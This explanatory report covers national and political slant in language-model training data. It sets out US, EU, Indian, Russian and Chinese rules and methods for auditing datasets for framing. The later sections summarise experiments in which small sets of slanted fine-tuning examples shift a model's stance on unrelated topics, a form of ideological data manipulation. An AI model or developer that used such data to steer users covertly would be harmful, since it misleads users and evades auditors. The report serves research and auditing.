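The government could still enforce neutrality through testing. It keeps the right to run automated assessments for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and Will notes that it can suspend use of a model at any time. The budget office's memorandum also still binds agencies, so those that rely on the GSA clause may need to add the neutrality principle themselves.

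The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued it as a class deviation, which takes effect before formal rulemaking, so the wording could change again.

### Disclosure in the European Union

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chat assistants, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The summary must cover post-training as well as pretraining. According to slides from the AI Office (2025), the European Commission unit that enforces these duties, it should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed. One purpose is to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights.

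The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template that providers fill in as a "common minimal baseline". According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, the template has sections for public datasets, licensed private data, text collected from websites, user data and synthetic data. An auditor could use the list of websites to see whether a model's pretraining text came mainly from one country. Demonstrations are harder to assess because, although the summary may disclose that another model generated them, it doesn't have to include the annotators' instructions, their nationalities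 or any sample answers.

These categories describe how a developer obtained text, but two sets of demonstrations from the same source can differ completely in their framing. The summary can therefore help readers decide what else to request from a developer, but it is poor evidence that a model is free of slant.

### Data for a particular place

The European rule closest to national framing is Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act, which covers training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems, such as those used to mark exams or screen job applicants. The provider of such a system must ensure that the data take into account, as far as the intended purpose requires, features "particular to the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. A general chat assistant doesn't become high-risk merely because it answers questions about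 history.

Suppose a company sells Italian schools a system for marking civics exams, and fine-tunes it on demonstrations written in the United States. One includes the sentence "the president can serve two terms", meaning the American president. Italy's constitution sets no such limit, and two recent presidents have each been elected to two seven-year terms. Such data would probably breach Article 10(4), because it doesn't suit the country where the system is used.

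But data can suit a place without being neutral. A system for Greek schools could meet Article 10(4) with demonstrations that follow the Greek curriculum on Cyprus or the Aegean and never mention the Turkish account. The requirement can therefore remove one country's framing and encourage another's. Article 10 also requires providers to examine data for bias that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but a one-sided paragraph about the Aegean wouldn't necessarily do any of these.

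Article 10(4) does not bind anyone yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, including exam marking, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended by the Omnibus.

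### Laws on borders and history in India and Russia

An Indian law of 1961 makes it a crime to question "the territorial integrity or frontiers of India" in a way that harms, or is likely to harm, the country's safety or security. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. A separate offence, added in 1990, covers publishing a map of India that differs from those of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency. It carries up to six months, and the prosecution doesn't have to show any threat to security.

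India's internet rules of 2021 require online platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from sharing content that threatens the country's unity, integrity or sovereignty. In March 2024 the technology ministry advised platforms to apply these limits to content from generative AI. An advisory carries less weight than a rule, and it isn't clear that a company counts as a platform when its own model writes the answer.

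Russian law protects an interpretation of history as well as the country's borders. A 2021 amendment prohibits publicly equating the goals and actions of the Soviet Union with those of Nazi Germany in the Second World War. It also bans denying the decisive role of the Soviet people in Germany's defeat. Both rules concern judgments about the war, which a fact-checker can't settle by looking up a date. A demonstration could accurately describe how Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, then add that both were aggressors. That addition might break the Russian law, but a history teacher in Warsaw would probably object to leaving it out.

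The Indian and Russian laws restrict what people publish, so they become relevant when someone releases the dataset or when the model repeats a demonstration to the public. Unlike China's standards, they don't require a developer to inspect an unpublished training set.

### A question about Arunachal Pradesh

A demonstration might answer the question "Which country does Arunachal Pradesh belong to?" India governs this area in the eastern Himalayas as a state, but China claims most of it under the name Zangnan, or southern Tibet.

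Chinese map regulations, in force since 2016, ban content that endangers national unity, sovereignty or territorial integrity, and require mapmakers to draw the country's borders according to official standards. For text, China's generative AI rules list damage to national unity among the risks that demonstrations must avoid. The table compares several possible answers with the wording of both countries' rules. A court or a company's reviewer might judge those answers differently.

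| Answer | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| "It is a state of India." | Lawful | Probably prohibited as damaging national unity |
| "It is Zangnan, a part of China." | An offence if likely to harm national security | Permitted |
| "India governs it as a state. China claims most of it and calls it Zangnan." | Probably lawful, because it reports China's claim without endorsing it | Uncertain, because China regards Indian rule there as illegal |
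| "India and China both claim it." | Probably lawful | Probably permitted |
| Map with India's official border | Lawful | Prohibited |
| Map with China's official border | An offence | Permitted |
| Map with both borders as dashed lines | An offence | Prohibited |

No map of the area satisfies both countries, because each requires maps to show its own version of the border. Labeling both lines as claims doesn't help, since that departs from both official versions. Map companies therefore show different borders to users in different countries.

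In text, the sentence "India and China both claim it" is probably lawful in both countries. But it omits who governs the area, and a traveller who needs a permit has to get it from India. The third answer is more useful because it includes that fact and attributes China's claim. It also fits the American principle of acknowledging contradictory information better than the first two answers do. Yet it is the answer most likely to divide Chinese reviewers, some of whom might want the word "illegally" before "governs". A careful editor would still choose the third answer, although the sentence that omits who governs is legally safest.

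Attributing the claims also doesn't settle which name to use for the area. The question uses India's name, "Arunachal Pradesh", and an answer that repeats it throughout follows Indian usage even if it reports both claims. Switching to "Zangnan" would follow Chinese usage. The third answer attributes "Zangnan" to China but doesn't mention that "Arunachal Pradesh" is India's name, so a reader could take the Indian name as neutral.

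### Why Crimea is harder

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and governs it as Russian territory. Ukraine's criminal code makes it a crime to deny or justify Russia's occupation of part of the country, so publishing "Crimea belongs to Russia" there risks prosecution. Russia's criminal code punishes public calls for action against the country's territorial integrity, and Russia considers Crimea part of its territory.

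The Russian offence is narrower as written, because it covers calls to action and "Crimea belongs to Ukraine" only states a position. In practice the limit is less clear. In 2017 a court in Russian-held Crimea sentenced Ilmi Umerov, a Crimean Tatar politician, to two years after a television interview about making Russia leave the peninsula. A cautious developer would probably avoid even stating the position.

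An attributed answer should be lawful in both countries if it reports that Russia controls and claims Crimea and that Ukraine considers it occupied, because it neither denies the occupation nor calls for action. But giving the two claims equal space could suggest that other governments are evenly divided. In March 2014 the United Nations General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity within its recognised borders. Leaving out this vote favours Russia, even if the answer attributes both claims correctly. Including it makes the answer more informative, though a Russian reviewer might then object to the whole answer.

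A developer could train different answers for different countries, much as map companies draw different borders. Users in each country would receive the framing their government prefers, and an auditor who tested the model from only one country would miss the other framings. The developer might also have to disclose this to an American agency, because the budget office's optional questions cover changes made to comply with foreign regulations.

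## Checking a dataset for national slant

None of these rules includes a way to measure national framing, so a checker has to borrow methods that researchers developed for other purposes, such as comparing senators' speeches or the language editions of Wikipedia. It makes sense to start with the quickest method, reading the dataset's documentation, which may take an afternoon and shows where to look. Coding answers with annotators in several countries can take weeks.

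### Where the answers came from

A checker first needs to know who wrote the answers, in what language, and which guidelines and sources they used. If a model generated the answers, the checker also needs its name and version. Chinese developers have to record both under GB/T 45652.

The Chinese Open Instruction Generalist (COIG), an early public dataset, is good to practise on because *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) explains how its developers built each part. The last column of the table lists where national framing could enter.

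| Part | Examples | Source of the answers | Possible framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 67,798 | English datasets, machine-translated and then checked by hand | American assumptions in Chinese |
| Exams | About 63,500 | Chinese school and civil service entrance exams | Official answers in politics and history |
| Shared values | About 3,000 | Model-written variations on 50 items from ethics textbooks and exams | Choice of the 50 items |
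| Regional values | 19,470 | Mainly web pages, for users in China | Views common on Chinese websites |
| Correction dialogues | 13,653 | A chat model working from a Chinese knowledge base | Whose account counts as correct |
| Programming | 11,737 | Coding exercises | Very little |

The regional set is probably a better place to start than the shared set of examples about values, even though those look political. The developers chose the 50 items for the shared set to reflect values common across the Chinese-speaking world, and they excluded political propaganda, religious beliefs and disputed claims. They describe no such rule for the regional set, which is more than six times as large.

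The exam questions need at least as much checking. Politics and history are among their main subjects, and models trained on the dataset learn to imitate the official answers. In the correction dialogues, a teacher corrects a student who has confused two things. The published sample, about hoverflies, is harmless, but the developers also favoured entries on historical and social events. The same format could present another country's name for an island as a student's mistake.

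COIG's quality figures don't show whether the dataset has a national slant. The developers hired 223 Chinese college students to filter, correct and rate the data. For the translated part, annotators rejected fewer than twenty of the 67,798 instructions, and inspectors found that they had labelled 96.63 percent correctly. But the annotators were judging whether a translated instruction was usable, so one that contained an American assumption would pass if the Chinese was good.

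Datasets also reuse examples from earlier ones. *COIG-CQIA* (2024), a later Chinese set of about 44,000 examples, includes a filtered version of COIG's values data. The paper lists the whole set as human-generated, although a model wrote most of COIG's shared-values examples. A checker should trace each part to its original source instead of relying on the newest dataset's label.

Translation can hide where an answer came from. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the American chip company NVIDIA had a model translate its English post-training data into French, Spanish, Italian, German and Japanese. Software then removed translations that were mostly in the wrong language, but that check would keep a fluent Italian sentence saying that "the president" can serve two terms, as in the United States. Zhang and colleagues translated general instructions but not those about values, because they thought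 the results would not fit Chinese culture. Their example was that English-speaking countries often encourage young adults to move out, while many Chinese families are happy for them to stay.

Language is also a poor guide to a text's point of view. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023) compared six collections of Arabic text and found the most Western content in Arabic Wikipedia, followed by international news. Alyafeai, Almubarak and colleagues tried to correct for such influence in *CIDAR* (2024), a set of 10,000 Arabic examples that human reviewers adapted to the region. *Palm* (2025) went further and collected examples written by people from all 22 Arab countries. Readers can therefore compare Moroccan answers with Algerian ones, for example, which they can't do with a dataset labelled only "Arabic".

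Many recent demonstrations come from other models, often foreign ones. NVIDIA's *Build Custom Reasoning Models with Advanced, Open Post-Training Datasets* describes an American dataset of about 30 million examples, of which versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated about 94 percent. Nearly all of Qwen's share is mathematics and code. The 39,792 chat examples, where national framing is much more likely, came from Meta's Llama 3.3 and China's DeepSeek R1. Anyone checking a dataset should therefore find out which models generated the examples in each subject, since the overall share can mislead.

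The foreign influence on chat is larger in a newer set. NVIDIA (2026) lists the data for its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, including about 1.29 million chat examples from GLM-5, a Chinese model. Another model chose the best of four candidate answers, so its preferences could also affect the framing. DeepSeek-V3 generated another 1.25 million multilingual examples. For some other datasets, the list gives the generating model only as "undisclosed".

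According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA's own audits found that some of the models that generated its data occasionally wrote answers that sided with "specific political entities" or promoted "nationalistic narratives". NVIDIA responded by deleting examples that matched patterns such as "our nation", "our party" and "our values". It used the same kind of filter for the 2026 model.

Such a filter is easy to run and catches an obvious sign of a home country. But the patterns NVIDIA gives as examples would miss every patriotic phrase in the Beijing travel answer, because none of them contains the word "our". The patterns would also match a harmless request to write the "our values" page of a company's website.

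Some developers act on provenance alone. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language pretraining text by website and topic, because Russian law suppresses accounts that contradict the state's. Someone checking demonstrations can usually be more selective. A Chinese model can write a fair answer about Taiwan, while an American annotator can introduce slant by copying a press release. Provenance helps the checker decide where to look for national framing, but they still have to read the answers.

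### Choosing which answers to read

Few demonstrations concern politics or other countries, so reading a small random sample is mostly a waste of time. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined a fine-tuning set for OLMo 3, an open American model, after removing code, mathematics and non-English text. Only about 2.6 percent of the remaining examples leaned left or right. A checker who read 1,000 at random would expect to find about 26, many about domestic matters such as taxes.

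A keyword search finds relevant answers faster. The keywords should include countries, nationalities, capitals, leaders, wars and disputed places, with every name that each side uses. They should also include expressions that refer to a home country without naming it, such as "our country" or its Chinese equivalent *woguo*, which is routine in mainland textbooks. The search has to cover examples that developers filed under travel, geography or history.

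Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the examples that the keyword search didn't match. Suppose 2,000 of 50,000 examples match the keywords, and reviewers find national framing in 10 percent of the matches they read but in only 0.5 percent of a random sample of the other 48,000. That implies about 200 examples with national framing in the first group and 240 in the second, so the search would have missed more than half of them. The sentence about "the president" is typical of those it misses, because it doesn't name a country.

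Finding no national framing in a small sample is weak evidence that the whole dataset is free of it. If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen answers and find none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 answers with no framing, the rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 500 examples in a set of 50,000.

### Comparing words

Once the checker has a sample, software can compare its vocabulary with that of a reference set, such as answers to the same questions by writers in another country. In *Fightin' Words* (2008), Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn used US Senate speeches on abortion to show why the obvious methods work badly. When they ranked words by the difference in how often each party used them, common words such as "to" and "the" ranked highest. When they used the ratio of the odds instead, the highest-ranked words were rare ones,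 such as "bankruptcy", that only one party had happened to use.

Their solution was to divide the difference by its uncertainty. For a word *w* in datasets A and B, the difference in log-odds is

$$\hat\delta_w=\log\frac{y_w^A+\alpha_w}{n^A+\alpha_0-y_w^A-\alpha_w}-\log\frac{y_w^B+\alpha_w}{n^B+\alpha_0-y_w^B-\alpha_w}$$

Here *y* is the number of times the word occurs and *n* is the total number of words in the dataset. The two α terms form a Dirichlet prior, which works like a little extra text added to both sides: α₀ words in all, of which α_w are the word in question. The prior prevents division by zero and pulls estimates for rare words towards no difference. Ideally, its proportions come from a larger collection of similar text. The score is then

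$$z_w\approx\frac{\hat\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_w^A+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_w^B+\alpha_w}}}$$

Suppose that "liberation" occurs 30 times in 10,000 words of one set of history answers and 6 times in 10,000 words of another, and that the prior is 2 occurrences in 1,000 words. With the prior added, the odds of the word are 32/10,968 in the first set and 8/10,992 in the second, or about four times as high in the first. The difference between the logarithms of these odds is about 1.39. The uncertainty in that difference is the square root of 1/32 + 1/8, or about 0.40, so *z* is about 3.5. The table adds two more invented examples for comparison.

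| Word | Set A | Set B | Prior per 1,000 words | Log-odds difference | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| liberation | 30 | 6 | 2 | 1.39 | 3.5 |
| the | 620 | 560 | 60 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| compatriots | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.43 | 1.1 |

Ranking by raw counts would put "the" first because it has the largest gap. Ranking by the log-odds difference alone would put "compatriots" first, based on three occurrences. Only ranking by *z* puts "liberation" first, and it is the only one of the three words with a *z* score above the conventional cutoff of 1.96.

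A *z* of 3.5 means the difference is unlikely to be a sampling accident, even when the checker tests many words. If 5,000 words had no real differences, about 250 would pass 1.96 by chance, but only about two would reach 3.5. The formula assumes each word is an independent draw, though. If all 30 uses of "liberation" come from two long answers about one museum, the score greatly overstates the evidence, so the checker should also count how many answers contain the word.

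The score doesn't show why the sets differ or which set, if either, is slanted. The first might contain more questions about 1945, which is why Monroe and colleagues compared speeches within a single topic. "Liberation" may also be the fairest word for the end of a brutal occupation, so a checker has to read the sentences before deciding.

Software for this kind of comparison often deletes very common words first. Monroe and colleagues advise against this because it would have removed "her", an important word in their data on an abortion debate. In a search for national framing, it could remove "our" and "we". Keeping every word still won't reveal a missing fact, and it may not reveal who is the subject of a verb, since "Police shot protesters" and "Protesters shot police" contain the same words.

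### Coding by people from several countries

Human coders can assess whole sentences. For each answer, they mark the exact words that express a country's point of view, then note which country's account those words match and how another country's account would differ. It helps to hide from the coders which dataset the answer came from.

The checker then needs to know how far the coders agree beyond what chance would produce. For two coders, the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

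$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is (*p_o* − *p_e*)/(1 − *p_e*), where *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people code 100 answers, each marks 20 as framed, and they agree on 84. If each had marked 20 answers at random, they would have agreed on about 68, because both would leave most answers unmarked. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which is only moderate.

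Ceron and colleagues had two people code the positions of 200 documents on eight policy issues, and the coders' agreement (kappa) averaged about 0.65. It was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.54 for openness in foreign policy, the issue closest to national framing. A team coding for national framing should probably expect agreement closer to 0.54, at least until it has tested and revised its instructions.

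Coders can agree closely just because they went to similar schools. If COIG's 223 student checkers had coded its history answers, they might have agreed almost perfectly and missed any slant they had all learned from the same textbooks. The same could happen with 223 American students coding an American dataset.

The checker should calculate agreement within each country and then between countries. If coders in Delhi agree with one another about an answer on the Himalayan border, coders in Beijing agree among themselves, and the two groups disagree, the low overall kappa reflects a national split over that answer. Replacing the labels with a majority vote would erase the split. With more than two coders, the checker can use a related statistic, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which also works when some labels are missing.

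Coding by hand is slow, so even a good team can cover only a sample. People who volunteer and can read the dataset's language may not be typical of their countries. They also notice loaded adjectives more easily than omitted facts.

### Swapping the countries

Another test is to swap the countries in an example and ask whether the description would change. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applied this test to models, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the names of the countries. It scored the two responses for inconsistencies and recorded which country, if any, each response favored. It counted a refusal as unequal treatment only if the model refused for one country and not the other.

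Bladon and Bent, in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026), used fixed scenarios with 28 pairs of countries. Each country in a pair took each role in turn, and the scenarios were paired with opposite questions, such as who is at fault and who is in the right. A model that always names the more familiar country would favor it on one question and harm it on the other, so the two effects would roughly cancel out.

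A dataset can't be tested with new prompts, but one way to adapt the test is to look for natural pairs among its existing answers. The Beijing answer praises the Chinese nation and its civilization. If the same dataset described Paris as a symbol of the French nation and encouraged travellers to explore French civilization there, its writers would simply be fond of promotional language. It would be national framing if only Chinese cities received such praise. Forty travel answers about Chinese cities and forty about foreign ones might be enough to tell.

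If no natural pair exists, the checker can change the country in an answer and ask reviewers whether they would accept the new version. A reviewer who approves "The army restored order in the province" about their own country may hesitate when the province belongs to a neighbour. If a model generated the data, the checker can also give the same model the prompt with the countries exchanged. This requires the exact version of the model, so the checker can't do it if the documentation identifies the model vaguely or not at all.

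Swapping country names works best for ordinary events that could happen anywhere, such as an election, a protest or a trade dispute, and poorly for famous ones. Exchanging Russia and Ukraine in an account of the 2022 invasion produces a false statement that a reviewer should reject. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues had a similar problem in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) when they switched the country labels on conflicting accounts of historical events. Sometimes the models' bias grew, and sometimes the models detected that the labels didn't fit. A difference after a swap is therefore a reason to check the facts, since two countries may deserve different descriptions.

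### Looking for what is missing

To find omissions, the checker has to compare an answer with references from several countries. *WikiGap* (2025) describes InfoGap, a method that automates much of this comparison. A language model splits two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, in different languages, into short factual statements. The software then searches the other article for a match to each statement and labels unmatched statements as gaps.

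The same procedure can compare a demonstration with several references, as the table shows for the earlier answer about the Panama Canal. All five facts are true, but the references are invented.

| Fact | American reference | Panamanian reference | Colombian reference | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama granted the United States control of the Canal Zone by treaty in 1903 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
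| American warships had helped to keep Colombia from stopping Panama's secession | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colombia's senate had rejected an earlier canal treaty | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A Frenchman signed the treaty on Panama's behalf | No | Yes | No | No |
| The United States later paid Colombia 25 million dollars | No | No | Yes | No |

The answer omits four facts, but a one-sentence answer has to omit nearly everything. The warships are the most serious omission because all three references mention them. Leaving out the payment to Colombia is easier to defend. If reviewers rank omissions by how many references include them, they don't have to argue about every missing detail.

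Counting the facts that appear in only one country's reference helps detect slant across many demonstrations. Suppose two countries' references each contain 100 such facts. If fifty demonstrations include 60 of the first country's facts and 15 of the second's, the selection is lopsided even if no single demonstration looks unfair.

The result depends on which references the dataset is compared with. Wikipedia's language editions are convenient, but they don't correspond to countries. China blocks Wikipedia, so the Chinese edition is a poor guide to the official mainland account, and writers from about twenty countries contribute to the Spanish edition. School textbooks are closer to a national account, though they take more work to collect.

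Another source is a dataset by Salnikov and colleagues, which pairs neutral descriptions of historical events with conflicting views from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. The researchers all work at Russian institutions, so a checker should ask readers in other countries whether the neutral descriptions seem neutral to them. The same precaution would be sensible with an American team.

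Splitting text into facts can also remove the framing. Software might match "Police shot eleven protesters dead" with "Eleven protesters died in clashes" because both report eleven deaths, and so find nothing missing. And the comparison can't reveal a fact that every reference leaves out.

### Using a model as the judge

People can't read millions of examples, so checkers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that rates or compares texts. It can apply the coders' instructions to the whole dataset, propose swaps and match facts. But its own training data may also be slanted.

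A judge model may favor text like its own. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared three candidate judges on about 2,460 pairs of answers on political topics, covering 16 languages and 11 models. The judge from the Canadian company Cohere rated answers from Cohere's own model as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. Google's Gemini, which became the judge for the main study, rated its own answers as even-handed 0.45 points less often than the other judges did. Anyone checking a dataset that GLM-5 generated should therefore avoid using GLM-5 as the only judge.

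*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that model judges performed better on European languages than on African ones, with a larger gap on cultural subjects. The judges also tended to favor the more widely used language when they compared two answers in different languages. A judge that compares an English account of a border with an Amharic one may therefore prefer the English account for reasons unrelated to its fairness. Translating both accounts into one language avoids this bias but may change the wording that the checker wants to study.

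A judge's national lean may also vary with the material. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared model judges with American and Chinese annotators on culturally ambiguous images. On average, the models agreed with the Americans about American images and with the Chinese about Chinese ones. If the same happened with text, a judge might accept each country's patriotic account of itself. Its ratings would then look balanced overall even though it missed framing on both sides.

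*Poli-Bias* shows a good way to check the judge. The researchers used Claude as the judge, tested no other Anthropic model, and told Claude to support each score with quotations. They had GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, score every pair again. For a subset, they hid the countries' identities from both judges to see whether knowing them had affected the scores. Hiding names won't always work, since a judge can easily recognise Russia from a description of a country that seized a peninsula from its neighbour in 2014.

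Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when framing is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers are framed, and the judge catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It will flag 180 framed answers and 490 unframed ones, so nearly three in four flags are wrong. People should read a sample of the flagged answers before anyone reports a rate or deletes data. They should also read some of the unflagged answers, because a judge that has the same slant as the dataset will miss the worst examples.

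### A large audit of open training data

Ceron and colleagues combined several of these steps on a large scale when they looked for left- and right-leaning text in the training data of three families of open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose families whose pretraining data did not overlap, so that a shared source couldn't explain a shared lean. For most of the datasets, they drew a random sample of 200,000 or 500,000 documents, then removed non-English text. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 classified the rest, and Gemma's label decided ties. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

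| Dataset | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 demonstrations | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
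| OLMo 3 preference data | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The post-training data contain less political text than the pretraining data but lean further to one side. The imbalance in the demonstrations may be larger than the table suggests, because the classifier missed more left-leaning text when tested on American news articles that people had labelled. It found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, often calling the rest neutral.

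The researchers also compared the data with the models' answers. They took 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries and asked each model about every statement 2,160 times, with varied wording. Across eight policy issues, the average correlation between a dataset's position and that of the model trained on it was 0.88, and for the OLMo 3 demonstrations it was 0.96. With only eight issues, the estimates are uncertain, and for Falcon 2 the plausible range ran from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. The researchers caution that a correlation doesn't show that changing the data would change the model.

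The audit shows that a small team can examine training data on this scale, but it did not measure national framing. The classifier put every document without a clear left or right lean in the neutral group, where the Beijing answer would almost certainly have ended up. Left- and right-leaning documents both often discussed relations with China, but the audit could not have detected a view of China that both sides shared.

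A checker could keep the same sampling and classifier tests but change the labels. An answer about the Himalayan border, for example, could be labeled as following India's account, following China's, attributing each account to its country, or avoiding the dispute. With these labels, a left-leaning and a right-leaning American article could well receive the same one.

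## Testing whether slanted examples change a model

The correlations that Ceron and colleagues found don't show whether slanted data cause a slanted model. Training on slanted examples might have no effect on a model's answers, slant them only on the subjects in the examples, or slant them on other subjects too. Testing this requires changing the framing of the examples and keeping everything else the same. None of the experiments below does exactly that with national framing, and possibly no published experiment does. The closest ones mostly concern American party politics.

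### How to design the experiment

Researchers could write two equally long and equally accurate answers to each of 200 questions about the Falkland Islands. One set of answers would include the sentence "Argentine forces invaded the Falkland Islands, whose people wished to stay British." The other would include "Argentine forces landed on the Malvinas, which Britain had held since 1833." The researchers would train one copy of the same chat model on each set, then ask both copies about subjects that appear in neither. Some subjects should be close to the training topic, such as Gibraltar, and others distant, such as a weekend in London or Buenos Aires.

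Any fine-tuning can change a model, so a third copy should be trained on equally long answers about something unrelated, such as baking. Two training runs on identical data also produce slightly different models, so researchers repeat each run with several random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other chance details. The raters should come from both countries and not know which copy wrote which answer. Fixing the test questions before training also helps, because then nobody can pick the ones whose answers happened to change.

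The table gives three invented results for the unseen subjects. Scores range from −1 for fully Argentine framing to +1 for fully British framing. Each score for a trained copy is the average of five runs.

| Original model | Baking answers | British answers | Argentine answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.08 | The framing spread to new subjects |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | Fine-tuning moved every copy, whatever the framing |
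| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.08 | No clear effect |

In the second row, a team that trained only on the British copy would have seen a rise from 0.10 to 0.28 and wrongly blamed the British framing. In the third row, the British and Argentine copies differ by 0.05. If the five runs on each copy vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of that difference is √(0.05²/5 + 0.05²/5), or about 0.03, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A team with only one run per dataset couldn't estimate how much runs vary, so it couldn't make this calculation.

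The second and third results would both count against the idea that framing spreads. So would a pair of copies that differed only about the Falklands, although this difference would still matter to anyone who asked about them.

### Openly partisan answers

In an early experiment, Chen, He and colleagues (*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, 2024) collected about 6,000 questions on six American political topics and had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from a single topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 then labelled the copies' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1).

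The lean spread widely to topics outside the training examples. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race, and some rightward shifts came close to the maximum of 2. A hundred left-leaning answers about gender were enough to move Llama 2 from roughly neutral to about −0.7 on immigration, while a hundred right-leaning ones hardly moved it.

Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 partisan answers into Alpaca, a general set of 52,000 examples. The partisan answers made up only 2 percent of the mixture but shifted the model substantially. Alpaca alone moved the model somewhat to the left, so the test needs an unrelated dataset as a control.

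These results probably exaggerate the effect in ordinary use, because the test prompt asked for an answer that "reflects a distinct political ideology". The experiment therefore measured which side a model takes when told to take one. A model that gives most users both sides could still score −1 or +1.

The finding does hold for somewhat newer models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on the same data and again found that the political lean spread across topics. They also found a small group of units inside the models whose activity differed between left- and right-trained copies on every topic. When they froze those units in Llama 3.1 8B during training, their measure of spread fell from an average of 0.63 to 0.42. Freezing randomly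 chosen units instead gave 0.69. The shared units therefore explain part of the spread, though in this test, too, the models were told to write from a political leaning.

### Defensible answers about economics

Demonstrations with national framing are usually more restrained than that. The closest match is an experiment in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026). The researchers wrote 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base, and had Claude Opus 4 produce a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer to each in a single request. The answers used dry academic prose and did not mention parties or politicians. The researchers checked that every answer was factually defensible, then trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set.

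They tested the copies on ten other subjects, including criminal justice, medicine and education, with a model judge scoring each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). On average, the right-leaning set moved answers 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning set moved them 0.17 to the left. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved. Judges from three other companies' model families or versions gave almost the same pattern, with correlations of at least 0.98.

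Slanted examples shifted the model even when the slant wasn't their purpose. Sixty-two practical answers about business finance, written from a market-oriented or a more interventionist standpoint, had about three-quarters of the effect of the academic sets. About 50 answers on personnel policy, which stressed discrimination and structural causes, moved the model 0.15 to the left. These results support the concern about demonstrations filed under travel or culture, since a slant in ordinary help can spread to other subjects.

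When Graham and colleagues mixed each economics set with an equal number of general examples, the left-leaning set kept about half its effect, but the right-leaning set kept a clear effect on only two of the ten subjects. A real post-training set may contain thousands of unrelated examples for every slanted one, so its slant could spread much less than the slant in these small, concentrated sets did.

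### Why the comparison group matters

The balanced answers make the results harder to interpret. The table compares the copies of GPT-4.1 on three other tests. The Political Compass is a questionnaire whose economic scale runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The survey measure uses Pew Research Center questions and is positive when a model's answers are closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. Extremity is scored from 0 to 1 on prompts that invite far-right views.

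| Training answers | Political Compass, economic | Survey answers | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −8.38 | +0.047 | 0.09 |
| Left-leaning | −10.00 | +0.072 | 0.17 |
| Balanced | −3.50 | +0.034 | 0.28 |
| Right-leaning | −4.00 | +0.008 | 0.28 |

The left- and right-trained copies differ on every test, so the slant of the answers matters. But on the Political Compass and the extremity test, the balanced answers moved the model about as far as the right-leaning ones did. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. Without the balanced copy, a reader might have attributed all of the right-trained copy's shift to right-wing slant.

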